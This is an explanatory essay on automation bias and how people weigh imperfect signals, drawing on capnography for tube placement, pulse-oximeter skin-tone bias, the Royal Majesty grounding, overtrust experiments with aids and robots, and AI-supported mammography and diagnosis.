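Seeing mist reduces the risk that the tube is in the gullet only from 3 per cent to about 2. The studies of misting were small, but even at the ends of the confidence interval the risk is 1.3 or 2.6 per cent. Hearing breath sounds reduces the risk more, to about 0.4 per cent, but roughly one patient in 230 still has a misplaced tube that the doctor has been reassured about. Observing both signs reduces the risk less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because the same misplaced tube may well produce both.

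Mist in the tube should do little to reassure a doctor, but its absence is more informative. If 1 per cent of correctly placed tubes fail to mist, about 10 correct tubes and 9 misplaced ones in every 1,000 will stay clear. A clear tube therefore has almost an even chance of being in the gullet, which gives the doctor good reason to worry.

The order in which doctors check the signs matters too. Cook describes a "dangerous fallacy" in which the doctor notes misting and chest rise first and only then looks at the capnograph. The doctor already believes the tube is in the windpipe, so a flat line looks like a fault in the monitor.

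### Seeing the tube go in

Doctors trust their own view of the tube passing between the vocal cords more than any of these signs, but they can misread what they see. If the doctor pulls hard on the blade, the opening of the gullet stretches and its edges turn pale and look like vocal cords. Anaesthetists call this *glottic impersonation*, after the glottis, the opening between the real cords. Chrimes and colleagues think an experienced doctor who looks carefully should be able to tell the two apart. But the mistake is more likely when the blade has gone in too far, the view is narrow, time is short and the doctor expects to see the larynx.

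A second look may not help if the same person takes it. In the cases that Chrimes and colleagues reviewed, the doctor who had placed the tube never discovered the error by looking again, but a different doctor often did. Something had already gone badly wrong in all these cases, so they can't show how often a second look succeeds in general. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a doctor brings the same expectations to both looks.

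Experience can make the problem worse. Chrimes and colleagues suggest that a doctor who has nearly always traced a missing signal to some other cause learns to doubt that the tube is in the gullet. That experience may even be accurate. Suppose the capnograph shows a flat line for every tube in the gullet and, because of loose connections and similar faults, for 5 in every 1,000 tubes in the windpipe. If misting is as common as before and 3 per cent of tubes go into the gullet, then in 1,000 attempts about 21 tubes in the gullet and 5 in the windpipe will show both misting and a flat line. The capnograph is right in four out of five of these conflicts.

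Suppose an expert puts only 1 tube in 1,000 into the gullet. Under the same assumptions, when the tube mists but the monitor shows a flat line, the tube will be in the windpipe about seven times out of eight. The expert is right to think that an equipment fault is more likely, but leaving the tube in could still be a terrible decision, because in the other one case in eight the patient may die.

### The 2022 guideline

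Chrimes and colleagues wrote their guideline for the Project for Universal Management of Airways (PUMA), with representatives of seven airway societies. They recommend a capnograph every time a doctor manages a patient's airway, and say that clinical examination must not be used to rule out a tube in the gullet. This excludes misting, chest movement, breath sounds and even a chest X-ray. Instead, the doctor and an assistant should each check for "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide" and say aloud what they find. It has four criteria:

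1. The level rises when the patient breathes out and falls when the patient breathes in.
2. The height of the wave stays steady or increases over at least seven breaths.
3. The peak is more than 1 kilopascal (7.5 mmHg) above the baseline, which is about a fifth of a normal reading.
4. The reading makes sense for the patient's condition.

If any of these is missing, and the team sees no obvious fault it can fix at once, the default is to take the tube out and give oxygen through a face mask or a *supraglottic airway*, a device that sits above the vocal cords. The team doesn't first have to decide that the tube is in the gullet. Chrimes and colleagues accept that doctors will remove some correctly placed tubes, but consider this unlikely to do much harm if the team can give oxygen another way.

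The default makes sense even for the expert. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a tube in the gullet does 100 times as much harm as needlessly removing one from the windpipe. Removal then does less harm on average whenever the chance that the tube is in the gullet exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. The expert's one in eight is far above that. If the harm were only ten times as great, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, which is still below one in eight.

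Sometimes taking the tube out is itself dangerous, for instance if the patient is likely to inhale vomit or the team doubts that it can get oxygen in through a mask. In that case the doctor must have a reasonable basis for thinking that the tube is in the windpipe, explain this to the team and call for help. The team then checks the position in one or more permitted ways:

- looking again with a laryngoscope, preferably a video one and preferably with a second trained person judging the view
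- passing a flexible camera down the tube to see the rings of the windpipe
- using ultrasound, if the operator has training in this use of it
- using the oesophageal detector device

These checks fail in different ways from a capnograph, but each is reliable only under certain conditions. The detector device can give unreliable results in infants, pregnant women and very obese patients. Blood or mucus may block the view through a flexible camera.

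Even when a check confirms that the tube is in the windpipe, the tube may be blocked, and then it delivers no more oxygen than a tube in the gullet. The guideline therefore requires the team to remove the tube if they can't restore the carbon dioxide signal, or if the patient's oxygen falls before they restore it. They must do so even if they have a plausible explanation for the missing signal.

### Nine cases and a slogan

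The UK's Fourth National Audit Project collected reports of serious airway complications. Chrimes and colleagues count nine cases in which doctors did not recognise in time that a tube was in the gullet. Three happened during anaesthesia for surgery, four in intensive care and two in emergency departments. Six of the patients died and one suffered brain damage. Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists says on its page *Sustained Exhaled CO2* that four of the nine cases, rather than three, happened during anaesthesia.

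Chrimes and colleagues estimate from the audit that such errors caused severe harm in about 1 in a million intubations for anaesthesia, 1 in 15,000 in intensive care and 1 in 10,000 in emergency departments. These rates are based on a few cases, and hospitals may not have reported every case.

In 2018, after coroners reported on the deaths of Sharon Grierson and Peter Saint, the College launched the slogan "no trace = wrong place" to correct a misunderstanding about cardiac arrest. Some doctors thought a flat line was normal when the heart had stopped, because blood would no longer be carrying carbon dioxide to the lungs. But chest compressions move some blood, so a correctly placed tube should still give a signal, though often a weaker one.

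Deaths continued, including that of Glenda Logsdail, a healthy radiographer who died in 2020 during a routine operation for appendicitis. According to *Capnography Positioning and Appearance on Monitoring Screens*, a statement from the Safe Anaesthesia Liaison Group (SALG), an English inquest heard that staff had mistaken the airway pressure trace for the capnograph, which shows exhaled carbon dioxide. Airway pressure rises and falls as the machine pushes gas in, whether the gas goes into the lungs or the stomach. Even an accurate capnograph can't help staff who are looking at the wrong trace. SALG proposed a standard screen layout, but a later survey of 9,052 capnographs in UK hospitals found 36 different layouts, and only 15 per cent of the capnographs followed the standard.

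The slogan also had a weakness, because some misplaced tubes do give a trace. Fizzy drinks and some antacids release carbon dioxide in the stomach. Blowing air through a face mask before the doctor places the tube can also push exhaled gas into the stomach. This supply soon runs out, so the guideline specifies seven breaths. If each breath removed half of the carbon dioxide, a first peak of 4 kilopascals would shrink to 0.06 by the seventh breath. A doctor who looked only at the first two or three waves might think the tube was in the right place.

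Cook, who had written the slogan's campaign, argued in March 2025 for retiring it. Many of the unrecognised cases had involved some kind of trace, and people had wrongly inferred from the slogan that "have a trace = right place", when a tube in the wrong place can also produce a trace. The RCoA has now replaced the slogan with a test for sustained exhaled carbon dioxide, which also covers traces that are small, shrinking or abnormal. A flat line still fails the new test because it meets none of the four criteria. The Difficult Airway Society also adopted the test in its 2025 guidelines.

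### When a missing trace means something else

Critics have objected that a flat line can have other causes, such as a loose sampling line, a blocked tube, a severe asthma attack or a large clot in the lungs. In *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement*, El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025) warn that doctors who follow the capnograph alone may remove a correctly placed tube and harm the patient.

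SALG's *Death related to CO2 monitor not working* describes a case in which a correctly placed tube gave no trace. A patient deteriorated after weight-loss surgery in a private hospital. The doctors could not get a tube in through the mouth, so they inserted one through an opening they made in the front of the neck. Nobody had attached the carbon dioxide sampling line to the emergency breathing circuit, so the monitor showed no trace and the anaesthetist concluded that the tube was in the wrong place. The patient died, and the inquest found that the tube had been correctly placed.

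El-Boghdadly and Pandit say that the doctors apparently followed the PUMA guidance and removed the tube. SALG's account mentions neither the guidance nor a removal, and El-Boghdadly and Pandit concede in a later reply to critics, *In Response* (2025), that the account gives few details. Under the PUMA guideline, doctors should test the capnograph before they begin, look for an obvious fault such as a disconnected sensor, and use other checks when removing the tube would be dangerous, as it plainly is after every other route has failed. The case is therefore a strong argument against the slogan alone and for checking equipment, as pilots do before a flight, but a weak argument against the full guideline.

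Chrimes and colleagues consider severe narrowing of the airways extremely unlikely to eliminate the carbon dioxide signal if the team uses enough pressure and gives the patient enough time to breathe out. Cardiac arrest does not explain a flat line during good chest compressions. In fatal cases, doctors have repeatedly settled on these two explanations while the tube was in the gullet. If the cause is instead a blocked tube, the patient loses nothing when it is removed, because no oxygen was getting through.

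El-Boghdadly and Pandit also relay doubts from critics, who ask why the threshold is seven breaths rather than six or eight, and what supports the figure of 1 kilopascal. The critics have a point, because nobody has formally tested the whole set of criteria. But any rule that a team can apply in a crisis needs a cut-off, and moving it slightly would change only the borderline cases.

Their best examples are of misplaced tubes that still give a good trace. In a trial by Markham and colleagues, doctors tried to leave the end of the tube in the throat, above the windpipe, and got carbon dioxide and adequate breaths in 93 per cent of cases. They required only three breaths, so the trial did not test the seven-breath criterion. *Right trace wrong place* describes a motorcyclist who met all four criteria even though the tube had gone through the front wall of his windpipe and its tip lay in his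 neck.

The criteria are meant only to exclude a tube in the gullet, and the motorcyclist's tube was not there. The trial is harder to judge because the doctors did not check exactly where each tube ended. El-Boghdadly and Pandit think the tips were probably in or at the top of the gullet. Chrimes and colleagues acknowledge that a sustained trace doesn't confirm correct placement, because the tube may sit above the vocal cords or too far down, in one lung. El-Boghdadly and Pandit are therefore right that doctors should confirm the tube's position by camera or ultrasound whenever they did not see it pass the cords, even if the trace looks good. This takes little effort once the patient is stable. Adding a check to a good trace is different from letting misting or breath sounds overrule a flat line, which the error rates do not support.

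### How a pulse oximeter can mislead

The pulse oximeter clips to a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light when it is carrying oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, so the device can separate the part of the light signal that varies with the pulse from the steady part due to skin and bone. It then divides the pulsing share of the red light by the pulsing share of the infrared to get a ratio, R.

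Light scatters in living tissue, so engineers can't derive the oxygen level from R by physics alone. Manufacturers ask healthy volunteers to breathe air with less and less oxygen, take blood from an artery, and fit a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is

oxygen saturation ≈ 110 − 25R

where saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. An R of 0.88 gives 88 per cent and an R of 0.72 gives 92. Skin pigment should drop out of the calculation because it belongs to the steady background. In practice it doesn't drop out completely, and if it lowers R, the display will show more oxygen than the blood contains.

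The best-known evidence comes from *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020), which compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. Sjoding's team counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88 per cent when the oximeter showed between 92 and 96 per cent, a range doctors would usually find acceptable.

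| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital | 88 of 749 samples (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 samples (3.6%) |
| Patients from 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 samples (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 samples (6.2%) |

The monitor therefore failed silently, showing an acceptable reading when the true level was dangerously low, about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The study used hospital records of race, which are only a rough guide to skin colour, so it could not show how the error grows with pigment.

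The error can also affect diagnosis. Clinics often judge sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night, by how many of the interruptions lower the patient's oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method identified roughly 20 per cent fewer of the interruptions in Black participants than in white ones. Researchers at Mass General Brigham could detect the shortfall because they also had airflow measurements, which don't depend on light passing through skin.

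A doctor who rejected the oximeter because of this bias and went by appearance would be using a worse source with much the same weakness. The traditional sign of low oxygen, a blue tinge to the skin and lips, is also harder to see in people with dark skin. A blood sample from an artery is a better cross-check, though it takes longer and hurts. Adding a fixed correction for everyone with dark skin would not work well, since most readings were not wrong by that much.

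### Testing on the right people

An oximeter's operating domain includes the people it measures as well as conditions such as temperature or movement. In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 per cent of the group if that was more. For most finger devices, the FDA looked for a typical error of at most 3 percentage points, measured as the *root mean square* (the square root of the average squared error).

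Suppose that a device is off by 1.5 points for each of eight volunteers with light skin and by 4 points for each of two with dark skin. Its overall error is

√[(8 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²) / 10] ≈ 2.2 points

The device passes easily, though it would fail if the manufacturer tested it only on people with dark skin. The 2.2 is correct for that group of ten but is of little use for judging the device in a hospital where most patients have dark skin.

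Many manufacturers may not have done even this much. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers analysed the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 per cent of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the 2013 guidance. A company could have tested a varied group without mentioning it in the summary, but a doctor reading the summary would have no evidence of this.

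In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, asking manufacturers to show that a device performs comparably across skin tones. Companies whose existing devices meet the new criteria could submit their data for review within 30 days. Undark (2025) reports that the FDA wants these devices to carry a label statement and proposes to list them online so that hospitals would know which ones had passed. The recommendations are not binding, and Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that they exclude wellness and sports products, which the FDA does not review before sale.

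Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who call the FDA's draft guidance a great step forward but fear it will cause unintended harm unless the agency refines it. They note that the problem in people with darker skin was first reported nearly 40 years ago. The FDA has still not put the new guidance into effect. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency placed the final version on its second-tier list for the coming fiscal year. The FDA publishes documents on that list only if it has the resources.

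## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and experiments on overtrust

Doctors usually can't tell from the screen that a pulse oximeter is reading too high. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had more ways to notice the error when their satellite navigation failed in June 1995. They could see for ten miles, and a second navigation system was working. They still followed the faulty system for about 33 hours, until the ship ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts.

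### How the ship lost its position

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came loose about an hour after departure. The cable lay unsecured on the bridge roof, where crew members sometimes walked, but investigators could not determine what pulled it loose.

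Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. It does not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its route, and it ended up 17 nautical miles too far west. The drift averaged only about half a knot and changed the direction of the ship's path by less than 2 degrees.

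The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, and for the rest of the voyage its screen showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. But it stood in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to an external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant and copied positions from that screen onto a chart every hour, but all of them testified that they had not noticed the letters.

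The receiver also sent the autopilot a marker indicating that its positions were invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the marker. The autopilot kept steering by the false positions, and the radar map kept showing the ship on its route.

The one alarm for this kind of fault sounded if the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed sensor, so the two results matched almost exactly. The hourly plotting was no better as a cross-check, because the chart and the radar map agreed only in using positions from the same receiver.

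### What the crew saw

A line of buoys marks the shipping lanes into Boston. At about 6.45 pm on 10 June, the chief officer picked up an object on radar just when and where he expected the first buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it visually. The object was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The officer told the captain that the ship had passed the first buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but didn't mention that he hadn't seen it.

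The second officer took over at 8 pm and received several more clues.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 8.30 pm | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | He acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
| 8.42 pm | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship, giving a position far west of the lanes | It is unclear whether he heard the call |
| About 9.45 pm | He has not seen the second buoy | He tells the captain that he has |
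| Shortly after 10.10 pm | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | He acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 10.25 pm | The ship runs aground | |

The red lights were on Nantucket. The island has radio towers, but ships in the lanes are about 30 miles away and can't normally see them. The second officer later said he had reported the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He had set the radar to a range of 6 miles, but a 12-mile range would have shown him the island.

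The depth alarm didn't sound either, because someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Nobody was hurt, and tugs freed the ship the next day, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Instrument flying in reverse

A pilot in cloud has misleading sensations and working instruments, but on the *Royal Majesty* the lookouts could see normally in clear weather and the main instrument had failed silently. The crew could also have checked the ship's position independently with its Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding.

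The second officer said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship had drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off its route by then. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

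The officers had good reason to think the GPS was reliable, because it had worked well on the ship for more than three years. Suppose, for illustration, that it went badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and that an officer would miss a given buoy one time in 20 when on the correct route and every time when far off it. Failing to see the buoy then multiplies the odds of a navigation error by 20, from 1:999 to about 1:50. At this stage, the second officer's explanation, that the radar had missed the buoy, was still much more likely.

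The red lights should have changed his mind. If lookouts are 50 times as likely to report such lights when the ship is off its route, the odds that it was off its route rise to about even. He seems to have explained away each clue separately, which ignores how they add up. Even a 2 per cent chance that a ship with 1,509 people on board was heading for a sandbank would have justified checking the Loran-C, which would have taken him a minute or so.

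The pilots' rule would not have misled him, because pilots learn to trust a set of instruments that they keep comparing, and he trusted only one. The NTSB recommended that navigation systems automatically compare several independent position receivers, and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. Faulty GPS has misled crews since. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes a cargo ship that narrowly missed a reef in 2022, when a marine pilot stepped in at the last minute.

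### An imperfect aid in the laboratory

Unlike an accident, an experiment can show how people would have done without the machine. Psychologists ran one in the 1990s and published it as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed figures. Eighty students each flew eight short trips on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events.

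Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Students who checked the gauges and map could therefore be certain of the correct choice whenever the aid conflicted with them.

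| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other averages from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one student in that group followed none of them.

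According to the abstract of the published paper, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better. They gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events when the aid was right and about 52 fewer per 100 when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. That assumes every mistake is equally serious, which is rarely true outside a laboratory, since missing one sandbank can outweigh plotting many positions well.

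### Why people don't look

Automation bias could arise because people never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that presented the automated and non-automated evidence side by side, along with how often each source was right. In one scenario, 70 students imagined an aircraft with an engine on fire, where the computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer.

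This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look. But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Later experiments found that some people who follow a wrong instruction have skipped part of the check, others have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, and others have looked at it without taking it in. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots describing their decisions also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

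The first experiment gives little support to the idea that people overtrust an aid to save effort. Students with the aid found the task as hard as the others did, reported working as hard, and were no better at keeping the circle centred. Those who found the task easy made more commission errors.

Another explanation is that people think the machine knows better. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. But if anything, the students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so a low opinion of a machine evidently doesn't stop people from relying on it. It is unclear whether students who rated the aid more reliable made more errors or fewer, because the text and the table in Skitka's report contradict each other.

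Commission errors correlated most strongly, at 0.66, with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. The students answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Still, people often make less effort in groups, and perhaps working with a machine can have the same effect.

### What reduces the errors

Skitka's second experiment used 144 students, working either alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events. Two people with that miss rate, watching independently, would both miss only about 10 per cent of events, but the pairs did no better than people working alone. The researchers had also given each "co-pilot" multiplication problems to do, which may partly explain this, though real co-pilots have other work too.

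Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. But students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of a possible 6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This training had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because in those cases students had no instruction to check.

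Accountability may help, but it seems hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Changing the display looks more promising than urging users to be careful, because students chose sensibly when they saw both sources together. On the *Royal Majesty*, that would have meant showing the GPS and Loran-C positions side by side on the main console.

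### Following a robot through smoke

In these experiments the aid was usually right. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a machine that had just failed in front of them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles.

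While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in. All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly.

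The result is striking but easy to overstate. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, and if the true rate of following were 80 per cent, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that all 13 followed it. Following it was also not clearly a mistake. There was smoke in the hallway they had used, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still be able to lead people to an exit. Some volunteers may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger.

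Smaller follow-up studies are harder to excuse. The robot pointed some volunteers to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave the way they had come in. A few even tried to follow its directions when furniture blocked the room. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. They concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

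In later staged emergencies, people again followed robots away from marked exits after the robots had made obvious errors, especially when the robot looked human. Crowds may be less obedient. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by one of the original team, mentions a simulated evacuation by other researchers in which only about 12 per cent of people followed the robot. Wagner knew of no other test of a physical robot with human evacuees outside his own group's research, so there was still little evidence.

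### When people give up on a machine too soon

People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. They tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even if it still does better than the human judgement they use instead.

Robots can lose people's trust in this way. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited more than 200 people online to escape a virtual maze twice, each time with the option of a robot guide. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one took a roundabout route of 90 seconds or led the person to a dead end and stopped. After a bad first round, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 per cent, and most of those who had lost trust chose to go without it.

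They were right to, because the robot always performed in the second round as it had in the first. The maze experiment therefore shows that people lose trust after an error, but not that they abandon a good machine. It also differed from the smoke experiment in ways that could explain the opposite results. In the maze, the robot had already failed at the same task, and people decided calmly beforehand whether to use it again. Wagner argues that people in a real emergency are tense and react to a robot without considering its performance, so simulations need support from realistic trials.

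How much one error should matter depends on the machine's record. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough guide. If a machine has succeeded s times in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For an unfamiliar robot, one failure lowers the estimated chance of success from 1/2 to 1/3. For a machine with 99 successes in 99 attempts, one failure lowers it only from 99 per cent to 98. Abandoning the second machine for a person who is right 80 per cent of the time would be a bad mistake.

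The rule treats all attempts alike, but some errors show that conditions have changed. If a GPS receiver with a perfect record reports that a ship is on dry land, it is sensible to infer that something is wrong with it today and that its next position will probably be wrong too. Such an error is an undercutting defeater for the machine's readings until someone finds the fault. It is a reason to stop using the machine in those conditions, but not to stop using it permanently.

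### How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

People trust an alarm less after repeated false warnings. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen the letters "SOL" and "DR" many times before, when buildings or the ship's own structure briefly blocked the satellite signals. The interruptions usually lasted a few minutes and did no harm. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the letters.

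They had probably also learned a worse lesson, that a real GPS failure would be obvious and that the absence of an alarm meant the position was good. In the earlier interruptions, the radar map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded. The crew relied on the backup alarm in place of the display it was meant to back up, which the NTSB calls a *primary/backup inversion*.

Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable if responding takes a lot of time or effort and the danger is slight. People seem to treat fire alarms the same way, which is a poor policy. Georgia Tech's researchers note that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds. Wagner says that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation, though false alarms may not have been the reason.

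Designers therefore can't make an alarm safer just by making it more sensitive. If a crew responded to an alarm only as often as it had proved true, an alarm that detected 99 per cent of dangers but was right only one time in ten would get a response in about 10 per cent of dangerous situations. A less sensitive alarm that detected 90 per cent of dangers and was right six times in ten would get a response in 54 per cent, so the crew would be much safer with it.

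## Doctors and AI diagnosis

Doctors can rarely settle a disagreement with an AI system immediately, as the students in Skitka's simulator could by checking gauges they knew to be right. If a radiologist thinks a shadow on a mammogram is harmless but an AI system has given the scan its highest risk score, a biopsy may settle the matter weeks later. If nobody orders one, it may take years to learn whether the shadow is cancer.

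Whether a radiologist should defer to an AI depends on which tends to be right when they disagree. The largest trials compare workflows with and without AI, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

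*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors using AI, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. A tougher test is whether there are fewer *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial's aim was to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse. It met that aim narrowly, since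 the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Without it, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused trouble. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many were of each kind.

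The trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, have the same ambiguity. They were 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. The first figure is roughly

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5 per cent

If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78 per cent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they were dangerous. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), and screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

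MASAI is good evidence for this way of using AI, but radiologists could still overrule the software, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done if they had always deferred to it. The screening programme did have a rule of deferring to the software on which scans got a second reader.

In a Norwegian study of two versions of a mammography AI, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening but only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, the scans for more than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of the cancers may not have been visible on those scans, and radiologists working without AI had missed all of them. Even so, a radiologist who reads a scan less carefully because of its low score risks an omission error.

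### Microsoft's simulated patients

The case for deferring to machines looks stronger in diagnosis from symptoms and tests. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

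*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file replies, giving only what a real question or test would have revealed. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of these replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. A second language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

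MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests and one checks for consistency. They debate before each step.

The formula for disagreements can be extended to questions with many possible answers. If the system and a physician made independent errors and never gave the same wrong diagnosis, the system would be right in about 76 per cent of their disagreements on the difficult cases and the physician in 9 per cent, with both wrong in the rest. On the typical cases, the figures would be 68 and 15 per cent. A physician who always deferred to the system would do far better than one who never did.

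This calculation applies to the simulation, which differs from a hospital in several ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually send such puzzling cases to specialists or teams. Allowing them to look things up raised their score by 14 points, so access to a specialist might well have raised it further. Some of the journal cases may also have been in the AI models' training data. To test for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training ended.

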